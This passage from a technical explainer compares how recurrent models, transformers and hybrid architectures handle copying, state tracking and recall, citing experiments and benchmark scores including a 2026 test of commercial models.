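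A finite automaton can solve the first two tasks, but arithmetic with brackets needs a stack. Allowing negative eigenvalues raised Mamba's parity score from 0 to 1 but barely changed its score on arithmetic with brackets. The best score on arithmetic with brackets was 0.342, which corresponds to about 47% correct answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Delétang and colleagues' Stack-RNN got 96.1% on the same kind of task, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

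### Copying

Jelassi and colleagues also tested transformers in the copying experiments where Mamba and an LSTM failed just beyond the training lengths. The best transformer, trained on strings of up to 50 letters, copied strings of up to 1,000 almost perfectly. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters.

Jelassi and colleagues found evidence that the transformer copies by searching the input for the last few symbols of its output and then producing the symbol that follows them. Suppose the input is K, A, T, M, A, P and the output so far is K, A. Searching for A alone would find both T and P as possible next symbols, but searching for K, A finds only T. Accuracy fell when the researchers planted repeated sequences of five or more letters in the input, as expected if the transformer copies this way. This method does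 not use a queue, and it can fail on repetitive strings that a queue would copy correctly.

Another test varied how much the network had to store. The network received a short sequence of symbols and a longer string, and had to return what followed the sequence in the string. When the sequence came before the string, the network could ignore everything until it found a match, and Mamba and the LSTM generalised perfectly to strings longer than those in training. When it came after the string, they had to store the whole string, and they did poorly beyond the training length of 30.

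The pattern was similar in language models trained on ordinary text, where Mamba models were compared with Pythia transformers, both with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting text, but even the smallest transformer copied passages much better than the largest Mamba. When the words of each passage were shuffled, the largest Mamba copied no 300-token passage correctly. The smallest transformer also beat the largest Mamba at finding a number in a phone book with 70 or more entries. As in the tests on random letters, the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to hold the passages they failed to copy.

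### Mixing recurrence with attention

Attention's memory grows with the input. In the 512 MiB layer described earlier, each new token adds 8,192 numbers, and the model can read any of them later. A hybrid model combines this growing memory with recurrent layers that track state.

Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It allows negative eigenvalues, which the Gated DeltaNet layers in some other hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, do not. In smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues trained models to predict the last token of short programs:

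- **State tracking:** The program swaps five variables, and the model gives the value of one. The linear RNN and the hybrid stayed near-perfect up to 128 swaps, but the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without negative eigenvalues, the linear RNN got 22% at 128 swaps, close to guessing, and the hybrid got 36%.
- **Recall:** The program lists some bits, and the model returns the one at a given position. The transformer and the hybrid remained at or near 100%, while the linear RNN fell to 68% with 128 bits. Guessing scores 50%.
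- **Both together:** The program swaps variables that hold positions in a list, then looks up one of them. Only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues remained near-perfect. Without them, it scored 57% at the hardest setting.

The recall result looks like another failure of learning, since 128 bits would fit in eight 16-bit numbers. The researchers proved that a hybrid can solve the combined task at every length. They also proved that a linear RNN cannot, and that a transformer cannot if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

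They also proved that a hybrid can evaluate nested true-or-false formulas if the input ends with enough blank tokens, which give the model more room to compute. A stack is the usual way to evaluate such formulas, so the proof suggests that a hybrid could handle some nested structure by another method. They did not test whether a hybrid learns to do this in training, and none of the three experiments required reversal or a sequence of pops.

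At full scale, Olmo Hybrid matched the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long inputs, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. Part of that gain came from a different method of adapting the model to long inputs, and the hybrid scored 76.9 when both models used the same method. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored slightly higher.

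### Written steps and tools

Writing out intermediate steps gives a transformer more memory. For example, it could write down the whole stack after each push or pop, then use attention to read the latest version and copy it with a change at one end. Each written token also triggers another pass through the network, so computation grows with the length of the text. Mishra and colleagues note that this lets transformers solve problems outside TC⁰.

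Generating text helps a purely recurrent model less, because the text does not enlarge the model's state. Once the state has lost a symbol, the model can recover it only if something outside the network feeds the text back in.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes recurrent models that use an external memory as a tool, sending it commands and receiving its contents as new input. For addition, the memory uses pointers to mark positions in the numbers. A Mamba model trained on numbers of up to five digits learned to add numbers of up to 1,000 digits. Two 1,000-digit numbers contain about 6,600 bits of information, but adding them requires only two digits and a carry at each position. The external memory stores the rest, much like a Turing machine's tape.

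Models trained to use such tools also generalised to larger instances of a coding task and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a recursive solution. The training examples included the commands as well as the answers, so the models did not have to discover how to use the memory. Jürß and colleagues trained their call-stack network in a similar way, giving it the correct push or pop at every step.

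Deployed language models may combine attention, written reasoning and tools, so a bare recurrent network's failures on strings do not show what these models can do. The 2026 state-tracking benchmark is more informative because it directly tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well when variables received constant values, but when values depended on themselves or moved between variables, accuracy fell to chance on inputs of between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A short program could solve these problems exactly by applying the updates in order, so the scores do not show how well a system would do if it wrote and ran one.
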